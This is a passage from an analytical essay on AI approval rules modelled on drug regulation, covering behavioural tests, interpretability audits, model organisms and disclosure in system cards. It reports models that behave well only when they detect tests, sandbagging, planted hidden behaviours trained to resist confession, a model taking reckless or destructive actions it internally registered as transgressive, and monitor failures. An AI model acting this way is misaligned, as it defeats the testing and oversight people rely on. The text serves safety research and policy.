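A regulator could also require developers to monitor real use, where there is no simulation for the model to detect. Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. New monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably. Another system, which reviews records afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the system to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about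 1% of the model's actions with access to that reasoning and about 50% without it. Monitoring is therefore a strong safeguard, but monitors also need adversarial testing.

Developers can withdraw software faster than companies can withdraw drugs. Anthropic shut down two models worldwide in June, while the FDA often takes years to act on a drug. But a developer has to discover the problem first. In its first search for incidents, Anthropic checked about 141,000 records and missed an incident from January 2026, which it did not find until August. Withdrawal also cannot undo a completed attack, and it does not work for models whose weights anyone can download.

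Models have one advantage over patients as experimental subjects. A developer can run thousands of copies, return to the moment before a decision, change one fact and see whether the model acts differently. Nobody can give the same patient both the drug and the placebo at the same moment. Anthropic's reruns revealed more about Mythos 5 than its original behaviour did. Repetition is most valuable when researchers use it to find out what a model responds to, not just to collect more clean results. In experiments Hua describes, Anthropic's researchers went further and altered the internal signals linked to tests, which made Claude Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less often.

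Drug trials also generalise imperfectly. Tecovirimat saved macaques from monkeypox but did not speed recovery in people, and most trials are too small to find rare harms. If regulators accept these gaps in drug trials, they could not reasonably demand perfect tests of AI.

This is a good argument against rejecting behavioural testing altogether. But drug trials usually mislead because later patients differ from those in the trial, or because the trial was too small or too short. A larger, longer or more varied trial reduces these errors, since a drug does not become more dangerous when investigators stop watching. For a model that behaves differently when it detects a test, a larger trial helps only if the model fails to detect some of the tests.

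## What knowledge of a model's internals could add to an approval rule

If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, its outputs in tests cannot show that it is unsafe. Its internal computations might, because somewhere in them the model has to distinguish tests from real use. A developer can record every number in those computations, but working out what the numbers mean is much harder. A regulator would have to decide how far to rely on a partial understanding.

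### Three rules a regulator could write

Drug law has a precedent for each of three possible rules.

| Rule | Precedent in drug law | AI risks it would suit |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural testing alone | Ordinary approval on controlled trials, as for lithium | Errors that testers can reproduce, such as misread scans |
| Behavioural testing, with internal evidence as support | One trial plus evidence about mechanism | Misconduct that tests reveal but may understate, such as cheating on tasks |
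| Internal evidence as a condition of release | The Animal Rule | Sabotage or large-scale attacks, where a decisive test would be dangerous or impossible |

Testing alone is enough when a system fails in tests the same way it fails in use. If a program reads mammograms, testers can count the scans it misreads, and nothing suggests that it treats test scans differently from others. Its developers might learn something from an explanation of its computations, but a regulator that required one would be setting a stricter standard than the FDA set for lithium, which it approved without a known mechanism.

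Internal evidence is more useful when a test may understate the problem. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less when its instructions mentioned a benchmark, so a low rate of cheating in an obvious test is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. If the developer found the model's internal signal for being tested, turned it down and saw no rise in cheating, the regulator would have a better reason to believe the low rate. Developers can already do this to some extent. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's work at Google DeepMind, Neel Nanda (2025) says that simple adjustments of this kind worked better on Claude Sonnet than more complex methods did.

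Some dangers have no decisive test. Nobody would give a model control of a real power grid to see whether it attacks, and a capable model may recognise a staged grid as fake. Testers can ask a model for help with a weapon without building one, but the model might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which investigators who saw only outputs could not identify the sandbagging models.

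A regulator could make internal evidence a condition of release for these dangers alone. The Animal Rule is likewise a last resort, according to the FDA's *Animal Rule Summary*.

### The Animal Rule's four conditions applied to AI

No published proposal appears to apply the Animal Rule to AI, so this is an original sketch of how its conditions could carry over.

The FDA first requires a reasonable understanding of how the poison does its harm and how the drug prevents it. A developer would likewise have to explain what causes a dangerous behaviour and why its training or safeguards stop it. Anthropic's reruns of the Mythos 5 incident show why both explanations matter. If the model had attacked real systems only because it thought they were simulated, clearer information about its surroundings would have fixed the problem, but in the reruns such information made little difference unless it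 was unambiguous.

The drug also has to work in more than one animal species, unless the single species used is very well studied. For AI, this would mean showing that a safeguard works in several test models that differ in design and training. Testing two copies of one model trained in the same way would be closer to testing two animals of the same species.

The third condition requires that the outcome measured in animals clearly relate to the benefit people need. For an AI model, the developer would have to count harmful actions, not mentions of being tested or the strength of an internal signal. Training might weaken such a signal without changing what the model does, just as some heart drugs suppressed extra beats without saving lives.

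The last condition concerns the dose. For tecovirimat, blood levels of the drug connected the macaque results to the human dose. An AI developer would likewise need a quantity it can measure in both the test models and the deployed one, and an internal signal that precedes misbehaviour might work. The developer would set an alarm threshold using the test models, then check whether the signal appears in the deployed model in the same situations and how often harmless work sets off the alarm. It would have to repeat these checks for each new version, because further training can change the signal.

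An approval rule for AI could also include duties like those the Animal Rule imposes after approval. It could require developers to investigate real incidents and tell customers which safety claims rest only on artificial tests.

### Models trained to misbehave

AI researchers already use models called "model organisms" as a counterpart to laboratory animals. They train a fault into an ordinary model so that they know what a good test should find.

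Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 of them, mostly to compare detection methods. They started with Llama 3.3 70B, which is much less capable than today's frontier models, and gave each copy one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is to subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another is to write the expected answers into a program when the problem is impossible, and present the result as a complete solution. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, either with 3,000 sample conversations that showed it or with 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the models then confessed when asked, so the researchers trained the models not to, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The 56 models cover every combination of behaviour, planting method and training against confession.

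These models have an advantage over animals because a developer can make one from the same base model it plans to release. But tecovirimat's animal tests were informative because the viruses shared a target, and nobody knows whether a deliberately trained fault works like one that arises by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such narrow training changes a small, easily readable part of a model, so a tool that finds planted faults may miss natural ones.

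Experiments on model organisms could also be biased in favor of tests that look only at outputs. A commenter on one of Nanda's essays observed that companies work hard to make a commercial model sound friendly, which researchers do not do with a model organism. A commercial model's outputs might therefore reveal less than a model organism's, and its internal computations relatively more.

### Tracing the computation behind an answer

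In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, arrived at particular answers. Single artificial neurons are hard to interpret because each one usually contributes to many unrelated tasks. The researchers trained a substitute for the neurons with 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable idea. They then mapped how the features influenced one another.

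When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. On the map, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. The map describes the substitute model, so the researchers had to check it on the real one. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered Sacramento. They had labelled the features before measuring the effects of changing them, much as investigators fix an endpoint before a trial. But their method guarantees some of the internal effects, so they gave most weight to changes in the model's answers.

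This explanation makes a testable prediction, but researchers cannot produce one like it on demand. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then saw only a small fraction of the computation. Their substitute imitates the original model imperfectly, and it copies the original's choices of which earlier words to draw on without showing how they are made. Understanding one map took a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words, and the records of an agent's work can be far longer. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the labelling of features, which saves time but does not correct the differences between the substitute and the real model.

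### Blind audits

In a blind audit, the investigators do not know what fault a model has. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with four human teams, three of which found the model's hidden objective.

Human teams are scarce and can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. It audited each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each audit with ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

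| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| The same, plus a tool that has the model continue many varied texts | 58.0% |
| The same, plus a tool that pushes the model's internal state towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used only the models' outputs. Tools that read or changed internal computations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained from documents with the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training. The hardest models to audit had learned their behaviour from sample conversations and had the stronger training. The average success rate on these models was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points.

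The honesty tool did harm because it often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these confessions. In other cases a tool produced the right evidence and the investigator failed to use it. In the model that wrote expected answers into its code, one tool flagged features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about code. A regulator should therefore judge a tool by whether it helps investigators find more faults in models, because evidence that looks relevant is only a surrogate for that.

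The benchmark probably understates what a stronger investigator could do, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025. But it is also lenient, because it allows nine wrong guesses without penalty and all 56 models had a planted fault. The success rates therefore do not measure how often the investigator would report a fault in a sound model.

### Internal evidence in developers' own assessments

Developers have begun to use such evidence before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6. One copy of the model turns a snapshot of the internal computations into a written description, and another copy tries to rebuild the snapshot from the description alone. The two are trained together to make the reconstruction accurate. The audit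 found cases in which Opus 4.6 had registered that it was being tested without writing this down, and the researchers confirmed their main findings by other methods. AI investigators also did better with this tool than without it on a benchmark involving a deliberately misaligned model.

The tool's training rewards reconstruction and does not directly reward truth. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, an independent commentary, warns that the descriptions can contain false claims and depend on which layer of the model the tool reads. It recommends checking repeated themes by another method before treating them as findings. Such checks sometimes succeed. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the rhyme "rabbit" before writing the line that led up to it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports the same kind of planning in Opus 4.6, found with the newer tool.

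Internal evidence can also count against a model. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that the model's internal computations indicated awareness that the actions were transgressive. Anthropic released the model anyway. No rule specified which internal findings should stop a release, so the company decided for itself how much this one mattered.

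### What a clean audit would be worth

The hypothetical model discussed earlier has passed a thousand tests, but there is still a 5.3% chance that it is unsafe and behaves well whenever anyone tests it. An audit that sometimes catches such models can lower that figure. The table assumes that the audit never flags a safe model. The 22% catch rate in the table is the average for the hardest group in AuditBench, and the 58% rate is the overall result for the best tool.

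| Share of such models the audit catches | Chance that the model is unsafe after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.3% |
| 22% | 4.2% |
| 58% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 0.06% |

Even a mediocre audit is therefore worth having. But an audit would have to catch about 97% of unsafe models for a clean result to raise the odds that a model is safe as much as a successful trial with 90% power raises the odds that a drug works. Repeating the audit helps only if it misses different models each time.

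False alarms matter too. If an audit caught 58% of these unsafe models but also flagged 10% of safe ones, only about a quarter of the flagged models would be unsafe. A regulator should therefore treat a flag as a reason to investigate further, not as sufficient grounds for refusal.

### Amodei and Nanda on reliability

Amodei, the most prominent advocate of using such tools to check models, hopes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) for a "brain scan" that would probably detect a wide range of faults, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He argues that a deceptive model's outputs are unreliable evidence because deception is what testers are looking for. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, though he himself bet on a dependable scan within five to ten years.

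But Amodei did not want governments to require the scan yet, because nobody could say what a law should demand. He preferred to require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before release. The tools are still changing quickly, which supports his view. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described in *Circuits Updates* an improved version of a tool that Anthropic had introduced in a recent paper. Noisy data had corrupted some of the original's readings, so a law that named that tool would have needed amending almost at once.

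In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda replied to Amodei's essay and criticised a view he used to hold. He agrees that outputs can mislead, but thinks people who make this point often forget to ask whether interpretability has equally serious flaws. The hardest problem he raises is proving that a model is not deceptive, because researchers who find no sign of deception may have missed it, and nobody knows whether they would need to understand 90% of a model or 99.99% to be sure. Barring a breakthrough, he expects neither interpretability nor judging a model by its outputs to become highly reliable against an AI far more capable than people, and he wants several imperfect safeguards that fail in different ways.

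One commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations cover perhaps 20% to 50% of the tiny parts they address. Nanda added that a part that seems to be understood can still carry information the researchers have overlooked.

Nanda has the stronger case on reliability, and the later AuditBench results fit it. But one of the alternatives he favoured, monitoring the reasoning that models write out, has since become weaker. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, told Transformer,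 a publication about AI, that this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute now". Developers therefore increasingly need internal evidence, but it is not yet dependable enough to replace the monitoring they are losing.

Both men's teams now aim at narrower problems. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's group used to aim mainly at a full understanding of models and now concentrates on work that can help safety within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of misbehaviour. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become a "big convert to probes", simple classifiers used to detect one chosen signal in a model's computations. A regulator could more reasonably ask about one danger at a time than require a complete explanation, which two leading teams have stopped treating as their main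 goal.

The difficulty of proving a negative also suggests that finding no signal for concealment inside a model is only a modest reason to allow its release. But if researchers find such a signal and show that changing it changes the model's behaviour, that is a strong reason to delay the release.

### Why an early demand could reward plausible stories

If a law required every developer to explain its model's behaviour before release, companies would supply explanations because their revenue would depend on it. Reviewers would struggle to tell whether those explanations were true or merely convincing. Speculative mechanisms on drug labels and after-the-fact explanations in medical software pose the same problem.

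This can happen even when a company is honest. If a regulator had required an explanation of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents in July before approving a release, it would have received the account that the company later corrected, and neither side would have had much reason to keep investigating.

A badly designed rule could also make the audit tools lose their value. The commentary on Anthropic's written descriptions discusses the risk of rewarding models whose descriptions look harmless. Training would then favour models with reassuring descriptions, whether or not their behaviour improved. To prevent this, a regulator could require developers to keep some audit tools out of training.

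A regulator could also require that an explanation predict something new. The developer would state in advance what should happen when testers alter a particular internal signal, and the regulator would choose the cases. An explanation devised to fit past behaviour would usually fail such a test. The Texas explanation passes a test of this kind, because replacing the model's internal signal for Texas with the one for California changed its answer from Austin to Sacramento.

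### Disclosing what nobody understands

A much less demanding requirement would follow the rule for drug labels, which must state when a drug's mechanism is unknown. Developers would only have to state, for each serious danger, what they had failed to explain about their models.

System cards already contain some of this. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. OpenAI acknowledges in its card for Astra that a model's awareness that it is being evaluated limits what the alignment tests can show.

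| Subject | What a developer has disclosed | What a required statement would have to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of tests | OpenAI: this limits its alignment results for Astra | Which safety conclusions depend on tests the model can recognise? |
| Written reasoning | OpenAI: Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor | Which kinds of misbehaviour could monitors now miss? |
| Reckless actions | Anthropic: Mythos 5 shows internal awareness that they are transgressive | Why does the model take them anyway, and has anyone tested the answer? |
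| Weapons | Anthropic: an uncertain judgement about Fable 5.1 | Does the judgement rest on outputs alone? |

Such admissions are easy to overlook in a long document. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, one part of the alignment assessment runs from page 99 to page 143. A standard heading near the front would help readers find the gaps and compare companies, as some outsiders already do. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares that card's transparency and verifiability with those of four earlier Anthropic cards and others from OpenAI and Google.

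The statement should also be more precise than the word "unknown" on a drug label. A developer could say whether it has no explanation, an untested one, or one that has correctly predicted the effect of changing the model's internal computations.

Disclosure alone would not make anyone look for the missing explanation, but a regulator could give developers a commercial reason to do so. If the cause of a serious danger was unknown, the regulator could require more varied tests, a smaller first release or closer monitoring, much as the FDA may want a stricter threshold for a drug whose biology is poorly understood. A developer could qualify for lighter requirements by finding the cause and showing how its safeguards prevented the danger.
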